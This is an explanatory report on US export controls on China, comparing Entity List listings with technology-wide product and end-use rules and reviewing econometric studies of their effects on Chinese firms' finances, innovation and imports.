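# Entity Listings and Technology-Wide Rules in US Export Controls: What Firm-Level Evidence Shows

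## How a listing and a technology-wide rule each restrict an export

The United States controls exports of commercial goods that could also serve a military purpose through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most exports do not need a licence, but since 2019 BIS has extended its licence requirement to a large part of China's trade in advanced chips, the equipment that makes them and the computers that use them.

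BIS can require a licence based on who the buyer is. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom nobody may ship goods covered by the EAR without a licence. This kind of restriction is called an entity-based control, or a listing. BIS can also require a licence to ship a product to a particular country, whoever the buyer is, which is a product-based control. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, such as making chips beyond a set level of sophistication. The package BIS announced on 7 October 2022 used all three.

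A company on a list can try to buy through a company that is not on it. A rule for a whole country stops even sales that raise no concern, and gives every buyer there a reason to look for a supplier elsewhere. The evidence on how much these weaknesses matter in practice is hard to interpret without knowing what each instrument does in law.

### The Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to a listing notice in the Federal Register (2025), adding an entry takes a majority vote, but removing or modifying one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

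*Part 744* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the legal standard for a listing. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not need to prove an offence. Examples of such activities range from supporting terrorism to obstructing a US check on where exported goods ended up. The committee can list an address alone if several suspect firms share it, but it cannot list a US person. Any listed company may petition for removal.

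Once a company is listed, a seller needs a licence for whatever items the company's entry specifies. For most entries, that means everything subject to the EAR, which cover much more than high technology. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the EAR apply to all goods of US origin, all goods shipped from the United States, foreign products with more than a set share of US content (generally 25%) and certain foreign products made with US technology. The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, and most of the usual exemptions are unavailable.

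Each entry also sets how officials review license applications. Under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Some entries combine the two. The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, a research institute, has case-by-case review for items needed to detect and treat infectious disease and for a few other categories, and a presumption of denial for everything else. Two listed companies can therefore face quite different restrictions, and studies that record listing only as yes or no don't capture the difference.

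An ordinary listing covers only items under US jurisdiction, which may not include a Japanese tool or a Taiwanese chip. BIS therefore adds numbered footnotes to some entries. Each footnote applies a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or software. Footnote 1 covers Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and its affiliates. Footnote 3 covers Russian and Belarusian military buyers and some of their suppliers, footnote 4 covers supercomputing organisations, and footnote 5 covers chip factories that BIS associates with advanced production. The licensing terms differ here too. For footnote 1 companies, officials review foreign-made items case by case if the items support only networks below the 5G level.

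A dispute in November 2026 concerned this point. BIS listed Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, with six related or similar firms in Southeast Asia, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the entries lacked the usual footnote on foreign-made goods, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported. BIS rejected the implication, and a Commerce official added that existing rules already give it jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad. On that reading, a product rule covered the chips even without the footnote.

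Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risk, put the whole Entity List at more than 3,400 entities in September 2025. Of the 32 names BIS added that month, 23 were Chinese companies. The regulations give no total for China, and any count depends on how one treats Huawei's British units, which are listed under the United Kingdom, and firms with several addresses, which can appear under several countries. The list has grown little since. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and late June 2026. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* indicates that the November 2026 names were the first after that gap.

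### Controls on products

A product-based control starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production equipment and the last three digits for a particular group of machines. Advanced computing chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. An exporter finds the product's number and then checks whether exporting it to the destination requires a licence.

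Thresholds determine which products in a category are controlled. In October 2022 BIS set two for 3A090, covering chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, soon sold Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and the computing power unchanged. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed threshold and adopted performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Any chip that scores 4,800 is now controlled, and a compact chip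 can be controlled at a lower score.

The controls have also expanded to more countries. The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, because BIS had seen Chinese buyers use third countries as transit points, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the same rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a combined score above 12 million. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold.

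### The October 2022 rules as a hybrid

The main rule of the package, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2022), combines product controls with other kinds of restriction, and its full title also names "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use; Entity List Modification". The chip thresholds described above are product controls, as was a new licence requirement for certain advanced deposition tools, which lay thin films of material on silicon wafers.

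The end-use part concerns chip factories, or fabs. BIS made a licence necessary for any item subject to the EAR, down to spare parts, if the seller knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or below, with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
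- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less.

BIS has since reworked the DRAM test around cell size and density. This part of the rule is close to a ban for Chinese-owned fabs, which face a presumption of denial, but the usual label of "ban" is misleading for foreign-owned ones. Under the text in force in 2026, officials presume approval for fabs whose owners are based in the United States or in a group of closely allied countries, so a Chinese and an allied company could make identical memory chips in the same city and face opposite presumptions.

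Another part of the package requires US persons, meaning US citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before they ship, help to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment is outside the EAR. BIS later exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. The package also placed end-use limits on chips and computers for Chinese supercomputers. Its only listing in the strict sense was the addition of footnote 4 to the entries of 28 supercomputing organisations already on the Entity List, which extended their restrictions to foreign-made chips.

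On the same day, BIS announced a companion rule that allows the government to place a company on the Entity List if officials in its home country persistently prevent US checks on exported goods, even if the company is not at fault.

The rules are thus product-based to different degrees. The chip thresholds depend almost entirely on the product, though later revisions have added tests of ownership. The fab rule depends on how an item will be used and on the nationality of the fab's owner, and footnote 4 depends on whether a firm is named. A study that estimates "the effect of October 2022" measures the combined effect of these rules, and the rule that contributes most will vary with the products and firms in its data.

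### Main measures, 2019 to late 2026

The dates are those of publication in the Federal Register unless marked otherwise; announcement or entry into force often came some days earlier.

- **21 May 2019:** BIS listed Huawei and dozens of affiliates, with a further group on 21 August.
- **19 May 2020:** BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and widened it on 20 August.
- **22 December 2020:** BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.
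- **13 October 2022:** the October 2022 rules.
- **December 2022:** BIS listed YMTC, a maker of NAND memory.
- **25 October 2023:** BIS revised the chip thresholds, added equipment and widened the country scope.
- **5 December 2024:** BIS published new equipment rules and about 140 listings together.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.
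- **30 September 2025:** BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends listings to majority-owned and half-owned companies. It suspended the rule on 12 November.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS opened case-by-case review for some advanced chips that had faced a presumption of denial.
- **19 November 2026:** the data-centre rule took effect, and BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **23 November 2026 (announced):** BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms.

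### One deposition tool, four buyers

Suppose a Californian company makes an older type of deposition tool, classified as 3B991. Based on that classification alone, the company can ship the tool to a commercial buyer in China without a licence.

If the buyer is a listed fab whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the listing requires a licence for the sale. The sophistication of the fab's chips does not change that requirement, though it may affect whether the licence is granted. If the entry carries footnote 5, the eCFR text excludes the company from the general end-use rule for advanced fabs, so only the listing applies. Since December 2024, a sale that appears to fall under the technology-wide rule can therefore be legally restricted by the listing instead.

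The same tool may go to the fab's unlisted sister company, because a listing does not by itself cover a separate legal entity. The seller still needs a licence if it knows that the tool will end up at the listed fab, since the fab is then the final user. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to the seller if it suspects that the sister is a front. Otherwise, a sister that makes older chips can buy the tool without a licence. The Affiliates Rule would cover the sister only if listed companies owned at least half of it, so the sister would remain outside the rule if the common parent were unlisted. The rule is on hold through January 10, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

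If an unlisted fab makes 14-nanometre logic chips with non-planar transistors, which are on the advanced side of the threshold, the end-use rule requires a licence for the sale, even though neither the buyer's name nor the tool's classification would. If the fab makes 28-nanometre chips, which are on the permitted side, none of these rules applies and the tool can be exported without a licence, with two exceptions. A seller who does not know which generation of chips the fab makes needs a licence for equipment of this category. A separate control also covers this class of tool if the fab is a military end user or the tool is for a military end use.

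If the tool is instead one of the advanced deposition machines in paragraph d of 3B001, all four sales need a licence, because BIS restricts these machines for the whole of China. The answer can also change if the older tool comes from a foreign factory. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how BIS has divided foreign-made equipment between two rules since December 2024. A product-wide foreign direct product rule covers a narrow set of machines for every buyer in China, and a footnote 5 rule covers almost all other chipmaking equipment, but only for fabs marked with that footnote. Most shipments from closely allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt from the footnote 5 licence requirement. The American firm can therefore lose a sale to a listed fab that US law leaves a Japanese competitor free to make.

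### Coverage, precision and leakage

Three ratios help compare the instruments. Coverage is the share of purchases of concern that a control reaches. Precision is the share of blocked trade that was of concern. Leakage is the share of restricted purchases that the buyer replaces, either through lawful substitution, such as buying another country's tool or a slower chip that BIS permits, or through unlawful evasion, such as using a front company that passes the goods on.

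In a hypothetical example, Chinese fabs want to buy 100 tools, 40 of them for uses that worry the US government. A listing stops 20 sales, including 18 of the 40, so its coverage is 45% and its precision is 90%. A country-wide rule stops 60 sales, including 36 of the 40, so its coverage is 90% and its precision is 60%. If buyers replace none of the tools lost to the listing and half of those lost to the country-wide rule, in equal proportion across uses, each control ends up denying 18 tools of concern, but the country-wide rule interrupts three times as many sales. Higher leakage is therefore evidence that one control achieves less than another only if their coverage is similar.

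Only part of this is visible in real data. Customs records do not identify which shipments are of concern, and people disagree about whether to count any advanced chip production or only production with a military link. Leakage through a foreign supplier shows up in trade statistics, but a front company is meant to keep leakage from being traced.

### Two ways of measuring an effect

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If the revenue of listed companies falls from 100 to 95 while that of comparable unlisted companies rises from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is minus 15, assuming the listed companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That assumption may not hold, because BIS does not pick companies at random, and a firm may attract attention because it is growing fast or has strong state backing. The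 unlisted firms may also gain customers from the listed ones, which exaggerates the gap. A country-wide rule poses a more basic problem, because it affects every Chinese buyer of the restricted product, so researchers have to compare across products or destination countries instead. Estimates for the two instruments therefore often measure slightly different things, even when the method has the same name.

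An event study traces an outcome before and after a dated event. With share prices, the researcher predicts a stock's return from the movement of the whole market, subtracts the prediction from the actual return, and adds up the differences over a few days around the announcement. With accounts or trade data, the researcher estimates the gap between affected and unaffected firms in each period; gaps near zero before the event make the comparison group more believable. Both versions need a date on which the news arrived, and the October 2022 controls have several possible dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security brought the equipment restrictions into force on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had already previewed the new approach on 16 September, as the law firm Covington (2022)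 noted. If investors sold shares in response before the event window opened, a study of the days around 7 October would understate the loss.

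## What happened to the accounts of listed Chinese firms

A company that loses American parts, software or machine servicing may make fewer or worse products, sell less and cut staff, and its accounts will show the damage. Accounts also cover private firms that have no share price and file few patents. They are a sensible place to look first for the effect of a listing, though they contain no record of the item the United States wanted to withhold.

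Two studies of listed firms reach very different numbers. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cut revenue by 58% on average, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, with no significant effect on solvency. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find a fall of about 6% in total assets and no significant change in income or research spending. Much of the gap probably comes from which firms and which years each study covers. (A "listed" firm here is always one on the Entity List. A firm with shares on a stock exchange is "exchange-traded".)

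### From 1,227 names to 149 firms

The MITRE team took its financial data from Orbis, a Moody's database that puts company accounts from more than 100 countries into a common format. Moody's gets some accounts from firms that want a credit rating before they borrow abroad, and collects the rest from public sources such as company censuses, tax filings and news articles. The database overrepresents larger and more international companies. Albertson and colleagues argue that this matters little because most of the firms BIS lists are also larger and more international.

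The public version of the Entity List gives names in English and no tax numbers, so the team looked up each firm's Chinese name and registration codes before searching for it in Orbis. Of the 1,227 listed firms with an address in China, the team found some financial data for 660. Only 149 met the requirement of at least six years of accounts, including three after the listing. The estimates therefore cover about one in eight of the 1,227 firms.

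Because the data run from 2012 to 2024, the three-year condition also excludes firms listed in 2023 or 2024. By the study's count, BIS added 491 Chinese firms in those two years. Most of the listings used in the estimates predate the October 2022 rules.

These medium-sized companies averaged ¥700 million in revenue and 637 employees before they were listed. Huawei is evidently not among them. Its research budget alone exceeded ¥100 billion in 2018, so including it would have made the average revenue far higher.

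### How the study builds its comparison

BIS lists firms in different years, which complicates a difference-in-differences. Suppose it lists firm A in 2019 and firm B in 2021, and A's sales are still sliding in 2021. A conventional regression would use A as part of the comparison group for B, and B's loss would look smaller than it was because A was falling too. Albertson and colleagues avoid this with an estimator that the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021, which compares newly listed firms only with firms that BIS has not yet listed. For firms listed in year g, the effect in year t is:

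ATT(g, t) = [average change in the outcome from year g − 1 to year t among firms listed in year g] − [weighted average of the same change among firms not yet listed in year t]

Each comparison firm's weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that a firm with its characteristics would be in the group listed in year g. A p of 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and a p of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.11, so the firms most similar to the listed firms count most. The team then averages the effects by years since listing to show how the effect changes over time.

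The team reports that the gaps before listing support the assumption of parallel trends. The method also assumes that firms did not react in advance, which is less certain because a firm that expects a listing may stockpile American parts. Stockpiling would increase its assets in the base year and make the later fall look larger.

The team used a second estimator to check the first and to study industries separately. For each listed firm, they measured how similar unlisted firms in the same industry were to it in revenue, total assets and pre-tax profit before the listing. They then drew one comparison firm at random, giving more similar firms a higher chance, and tracked how the gap between the two firms changed from the year before the listing. They repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. The comparison firms averaged ¥578 million in revenue, much closer to the listed firms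 than the ¥142 million average for all 115,333 unlisted firms in the data. The same outcomes fell under both estimators.

The ranges around the matched estimates show how much a result varies depending on which comparison firms are drawn. They do not include the uncertainty that comes from having few listed firms, so they are not ordinary confidence intervals.

### What fell and what held steady

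| Outcome | Average change after listing (five-year horizon) |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Operating revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Current liabilities (debts due within a year) | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Pre-tax profit, solvency ratio, current ratio | No significant change |

The losses grow over time. Revenue is 35% lower in the first year and 82% lower in the fifth, and employment goes from 17% to 64% lower. The study measures these outcomes in logarithms, and its text does not mention converting the coefficients into percentages. If the 58% fall in revenue is an unconverted coefficient of −0.58, the actual fall is about 44%, and the fifth-year fall is about 56% rather than 82%.

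Albertson and colleagues found that staff numbers fell more slowly than sales, and that physical assets such as buildings and machinery did not change significantly. They conclude that listed firms spend their cash first and put off cutting staff or selling equipment for as long as they can. The solvency ratio, the share of a firm's assets financed by its owners rather than its lenders, can stay level while a firm shrinks if its debts shrink at the same rate. Current liabilities fell by slightly more than total assets.

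The rows of the table may not be directly comparable, because each outcome probably covers a different group of firms. In the study's summary statistics, the average unlisted firm has ¥490 million in cash but only ¥170 million in total assets, which is impossible if both averages cover the same firms. The firms that report their cash are presumably fewer and larger.

The team offers three explanations for why a control on a firm's purchases could reduce its sales by this much. The firm's products may get worse without American components, it may lack the parts to fill orders, or customers may treat the listing as a warning and buy elsewhere. The firms' accounts can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for policy. A warning to customers could hurt even a firm that buys nothing American, and a rule that restricts a product without naming any buyer would not create that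 warning.

Revenue fell in every industry group, and sooner in electronics and computers than elsewhere. Computer firms also cut staff within a year, while costs rose at electronics firms. Yet neither of these industries, which the chip controls target, shows a significant change in total assets, intangible assets or current liabilities, so the falls in the table come mainly from other industries. The team speculates that state support or easier access to domestic finance may protect some of the most exposed firms. The industry samples are small, so the team follows them for only three years after listing.

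None of these figures measures the effect of the technology-wide rules. The comparison firms come from the same industries and have faced the same country-wide controls since 2022. Any effect those controls had on both groups therefore drops out of the estimate, so the 58% is the additional effect of being listed.

### The firms that are missing

Orbis does not distinguish a company that has closed from one that has stopped reporting. The study keeps only firms with three years of accounts after listing, so it leaves out every firm that failed quickly. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an effect on solvency is partly to be expected for this reason. Their evidence shows that listed firms which survive remain solvent, but not how many survive.

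The missing firms could bias the revenue estimate in either direction. Suppose BIS lists ten firms, and the eight that keep reporting lose 40% of their revenue. If the other two went out of business, the true average loss is 52%. But many firms report to Orbis because they want to borrow abroad, and a listed firm may turn to Chinese state banks instead and disappear from the data while doing well. If the two missing firms did that and grew by 20%, the true average loss is 28%.

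The growth of the effect from 35% to 82% has a similar weakness. Only firms that BIS listed before 2020 have five years of accounts afterwards, while the first-year figure also includes firms listed later. If BIS chose more vulnerable targets in the earlier years, some of the increase may reflect the change in which firms make up the average. The same doubt applies to the partial recovery of intangible assets in years four and five, which the team tentatively attributes to new patents.

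The data also miss new affiliates, to which a listed company can move contracts and staff. The Wire China reported that Huawei alone had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List's restrictions in the summer before the Affiliates Rule. If Orbis holds accounts only for the listed legal entity, such a move looks like a collapse in revenue even when the group as a whole has lost very little. The subsidiary could also end up among the unlisted comparison firms, where its growth would widen the measured gap between listed and unlisted firms. Accounts for the whole group would avoid this problem.

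### Research spending and the shrinking denominator

Hayakawa and Yang, in a paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, treat affiliates differently. Their data cover manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. If BIS has listed any part of a corporate group, they count all of the group's exchange-traded companies as listed. This captures transfers within the group better, but it also dilutes the estimate because some of those companies may never have lost a supplier.

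The study estimates each firm's chance of being listed from its labour productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and government subsidies in the previous year, then pairs each newly listed firm with the unlisted firm whose estimated chance was closest. BIS was more likely to list productive and heavily subsidised firms.

Total assets fell by about 6% in the first year on the list. The MITRE team found a much larger loss of 36%, but that figure is an average over five years and includes private firms. The 6% fall is also uncertain. When Hayakawa and Yang switched to the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator, they found a statistically insignificant rise of about 6%, and the test for parallel trends before the listing failed for assets.

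The two studies suggest similar job losses. Hayakawa and Yang find that labour productivity was about 12% higher a year after listing, and suggest that the sanctions pushed firms to become more cost-efficient. But they define productivity as income divided by employees, and income did not rise. Their productivity and income estimates together imply that the workforce shrank by about 18%. This figure is rough because the income estimate is imprecise, but it is close to the 17% first-year fall in employment in the MITRE study.

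Spending on research and development (R&D) did not change significantly at any point. This conflicts with several earlier studies, which found that listed firms became more research-intensive. Hayakawa and Yang point out that those studies usually divide R&D spending by total assets, so the ratio can rise simply because assets fall. A firm with ¥1,000 million in assets that spends ¥50 million on R&D has an intensity of 5%. If its assets fall by 6% to ¥940 million and its R&D spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3%. With the MITRE team's 36% fall in assets, the ratio would rise by more than half.

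This is a good reason to distrust R&D intensity as a measure of how firms respond to a listing, but it is less clear that it explains the earlier results. The ratio did not rise in Hayakawa and Yang's own data, because R&D spending fell by about as much as assets, although the estimated fall in R&D spending was not statistically significant.

### Inventories and subsidies

The study also separates listed firms by how officials review licence applications to supply them. Firms under case-by-case review increased their inventories by about 15%, which the authors interpret as stockpiling in case the terms became stricter. Firms facing a presumption of denial did not increase their inventories, but they received roughly 30% more in government subsidies. The authors suggest that Beijing gives priority to the firms under the tightest restrictions. Across all listed firms, the rise in subsidies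 appears only in the first year.

The inventory result is based on very few companies. The study's summary statistics imply that only about 25 of its 15,653 firm-year observations were under case-by-case review. The subsidy estimate for this group is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the other group's, so the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker for subsidies than for inventories.

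Stockpiling and subsidies would both help to explain how a firm could lose access to American suppliers and still maintain its research budget. Stockpiles last only until the parts run out or become obsolete, and Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the Chinese government can keep subsidising listed firms as their number grows. Subsidies also make a firm's accounts look healthier than they otherwise would, which is another reason not to treat steady solvency as evidence that a listing did little damage.

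### Patents

Studies disagree on whether patenting rises or falls at listed firms. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper that identifies 182 listed firms in a global patent database, find that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Han, Jiang and Mei, in a 2024 article in *Management Science*, also find that US sanctions hurt the targeted firms, while companies upstream of them produced more original innovations. In contrast, Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, find that innovation output rose at listed firms, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in both patent applications and R&D. The results may differ partly because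 the studies cover different firms. The two that find increases at listed firms use companies traded on China's domestic exchanges, which make up only 46 of the 670 listed entities in Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data. Such companies are large and well placed to receive subsidies, whereas the World Bank sample includes any Chinese firm that patents regularly. The periods also differ, as the World Bank's main estimates cover firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019. Research has also increased after other kinds of export controls. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, find such an increase after a 2007 rule on products with military uses.

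### What a firm's accounts cannot show

Albertson and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that export controls soon lose their force as supply chains adjust. The evidence supports this argument for the listed companies' finances, but they also write that the results "say nothing about stopping the diffusion of U.S. technology".

Changes in a listed firm's revenue don't show whether a control kept American technology out of China. Suppose a listed chip factory can no longer buy an American etching machine, and an unlisted Chinese competitor buys it and takes over the factory's customers. The factory's revenue collapses and the competitor's grows, so a difference-in-differences estimate would show a large effect even though the machine still reached China. Conversely, a listed firm may replace American parts with Chinese ones and keep its revenue steady. Its accounts would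 then show no damage even though the control kept the American parts out.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have found that listed firms form links with new Chinese and other non-American suppliers, and Hayakawa and Yang mention purchases through unlisted firms as one possible reason why research spending held steady. Neither is visible in company accounts, because an income statement gives the total cost of a firm's inputs but not who made them or how the firm obtained them. A chip bought through a front company and a lawful Chinese substitute can therefore appear on the same line.

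## How Chinese importers responded to a product rule: the 2007 military end-use controls

Customs records are more detailed than company accounts because each entry gives the product, the country it came from and the firm that bought it. Liu and colleagues, four economists at Fudan University, MIT and Harvard, joined Chinese customs records to data on research and patents to see how manufacturers reacted when BIS restricted a set of products for the whole of China in June 2007. Theirs is the closest firm-level study of a product-based control. The restricted goods were mostly machine tools, aircraft engines, instruments and telecoms equipment. The rule became known as the "China Military Catch-All Rule", but it was milder than that name suggests.

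### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in July 2006 and received 57 comments. The final rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), covers about 20 product areas that had not needed a licence for China, including lasers, navigation systems and certain composite materials. A seller needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will go to a military end use in China, or if BIS informs it of this. A Chinese car-parts factory could therefore still buy a covered lathe for civilian use without a licence. Officials review applications case by case and refuse them if the item would contribute materially to China's military capabilities, contrary to US security interests.

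The 2007 rule is an end-use control attached to a list of products. Some commenters asked BIS to name the military buyers instead, since exporters who sell through distributors often do not know who will use the goods. BIS refused, saying the control depends on how an item will be used, not on who uses it. Two weeks earlier, however, it had proposed widening the Entity List criteria to include military end users. The 2007 rule also created a list of "validated end-users", Chinese companies with a record of purely civil activity that could receive specified goods without individual licences.

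BIS expected the rule to have little effect on trade. It estimated that the military test would require licences for about $5 million of goods a year. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, estimated in his 2007 slides, *Final Revisions to Export Controls for the People's Republic of China (PRC)*, that the list of validated buyers could free about $100 million of exports a year from individual licences. If the rule caused a large fall in trade, most of it must have come from exporters giving up sales that were still lawful, which would be a sign of low precision. Liu and colleagues think exporters did give up such sales, because small and medium-sized US firms had difficulty tracing their customers' military ties and many avoided any sale that carried legal risk.

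### The goods that BIS dropped from the draft

The draft rule covered 47 control numbers, 26 of them for physical goods, and the final rule covered 31, 17 of them for physical goods. The rest were for software and technology. Liu and colleagues matched the physical goods to six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, the product classification that customs offices use worldwide, and found 77 codes for the draft and 59 for the final rule. They used the 18 codes that BIS dropped to define a comparison group. A firm counts as exposed if it imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and belongs to the comparison group if it imported dropped products but no controlled ones. The sample has about 10,400 manufacturers with annual sales above ¥5 million and covers 2000 to 2013, except 2010.

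The estimate is a difference-in-differences:

outcome of a firm in a year = β × (exposed firm, 2007 or later) + firm effect + county-by-year effect + controls

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the county-by-year effect removes changes that all firms in a county share. The controls let firms with different sales growth, research spending and patenting before 2007 follow different paths afterwards. β is the extra change at exposed firms after these adjustments.

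This design is attractive because BIS had thought all 77 products sensitive enough to put in the draft. For example, one kind of instrument for checking semiconductor wafers stayed on the list and another came off. But BIS did not drop products at random. It removed items that had limited military use, were easy to get from other suppliers, especially inside China, and had a high volume of US sales. Military usefulness counted most. Exposed firms had therefore been buying goods with fewer alternative suppliers, and they may also have been more technically ambitious and about to expand their research anyway.

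### What changed at exposed firms

The team also estimated the effect in two other ways. It matched each exposed firm with a comparison firm that had similar sales, capital, staff, research and patents. It also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison firms so that their earlier trend is parallel to that of the exposed firms.

| Outcome | Share of firms, main estimate (points) | Matched firms (points) | Synthetic (points) | Amount, main estimate |
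|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | −18.2 | −14.5 | −14.2 | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from other countries | −3.8 | −10.7 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | −10.1 | −15.2 | −7.5 | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +3.6 | Not significant | Not significant | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +2.8 | +5.3 | Not significant | +41.3% |
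| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +1.1 | +6.7 | +1.2 | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +2.3 | +4.9 | Not significant | +30.4% |

The percentages in the last column are easy to misread. Most firms bought no controlled goods from the United States in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so the team measured amounts with a substitute:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

The import measure is zero when a firm imports nothing and behaves like a logarithm when imports are large. Before 2007, US imports averaged 3.69 on this scale, which converts back to about 20 units of currency per firm. The estimated fall of 2.20 takes that to about 2 units, a drop of 89.5%. This percentage is not the share of import dollars lost. A firm that stops buying $100,000 of goods a year falls by 12.2 points, so the average would fall by 2.2 if 18 firms in every 100 did that and the others changed nothing.

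### How much of the import fall the rule caused

Part of the fall probably comes from how the study sorts firms. It classifies a firm as exposed if it imported a controlled product at least once between 2000 and 2006. If every firm had a 10% chance of importing one in any year, and BIS never issued a rule, about 52% of firms would be classified as exposed. Their average rate of buying in those seven years would be 19%, because the group leaves out firms that never bought, and it would drop to 10% from 2007. The comparison firms, which by definition bought nothing in those seven years, would go from zero to 10%. The study would then estimate a fall of 19 points, starting exactly in 2007, with no rule in place. Real firms buy more consistently than this, so the actual distortion should be smaller, but the study's estimate is only 18.2 points.

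Imports from other countries suggest that sorting is not the full explanation. The same sorting applies to them, yet the share of firms buying from other countries fell by only 3.8 points. Sorting alone could produce the larger fall for American goods only if firms bought them much more sporadically than European or Japanese goods.

Liu and colleagues also compared products instead of firms, which largely avoids the problem because the dropped goods now appear in the data beside the controlled ones. The probability of importing a controlled product from the United States fell by 5 percentage points, from an average of 24%, but the estimate is not statistically significant, which the team attributes to the small number of products. The comparison also allows each four-digit product family its own year-to-year changes, so only families with both controlled and dropped codes inform the estimate.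 In the study's product lists, only two families have both, and they contain just four of the 59 controlled codes, all for measuring instruments, so the result is weak evidence either way.

A revision of the Harmonized System, the classification behind the product codes, also took effect on 1 January 2007. It affected 773 of the 5,224 six-digit codes, mainly for information technology and communications products, according to *The Harmonized System*, a World Trade Organization staff paper (Yu 2008). Some codes disappeared, some received a new number with the same contents, and others kept their number but changed contents, according to the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables 2002-2007*. The 59 controlled codes include telephone switching equipment, radio transmitters and parts for both. If a researcher kept counting a deleted code, imports under it would drop to zero at once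 from every country. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they linked the old codes to the new ones. A break in the codes could help explain why imports already fell sharply in 2007, when the rule applied for only half the year, but it would not explain why imports of American goods fell so much more than others.

Exposed firms' imports also rose slightly before 2007. The team suggests that firms may have anticipated the rule and argues that a rising trend biases the estimates against finding a fall. That is right if imports would otherwise have kept rising. But if buyers were stockpiling after the draft rule appeared in July 2006, the year-by-year estimates start from an unusually high base and overstate the fall.

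Six-digit codes are much broader than the items BIS controlled. The controlled group includes portable computers, headphones, ball bearings and electric lamps, because some specialised version of each shares a code with the ordinary kind. A manufacturer that imported ordinary headphones in 2003 can therefore count as exposed. The 59 codes made up 6.2% of China's imports from the United States between 2000 and 2006, against 4.2% for the dropped codes, although Borman described the items that stayed on the list as "generally end-products or items not exported in high volumes". Misclassifying firms in this way normally shrinks an estimate, so it is harder to attribute a fall of this size to the rule alone.

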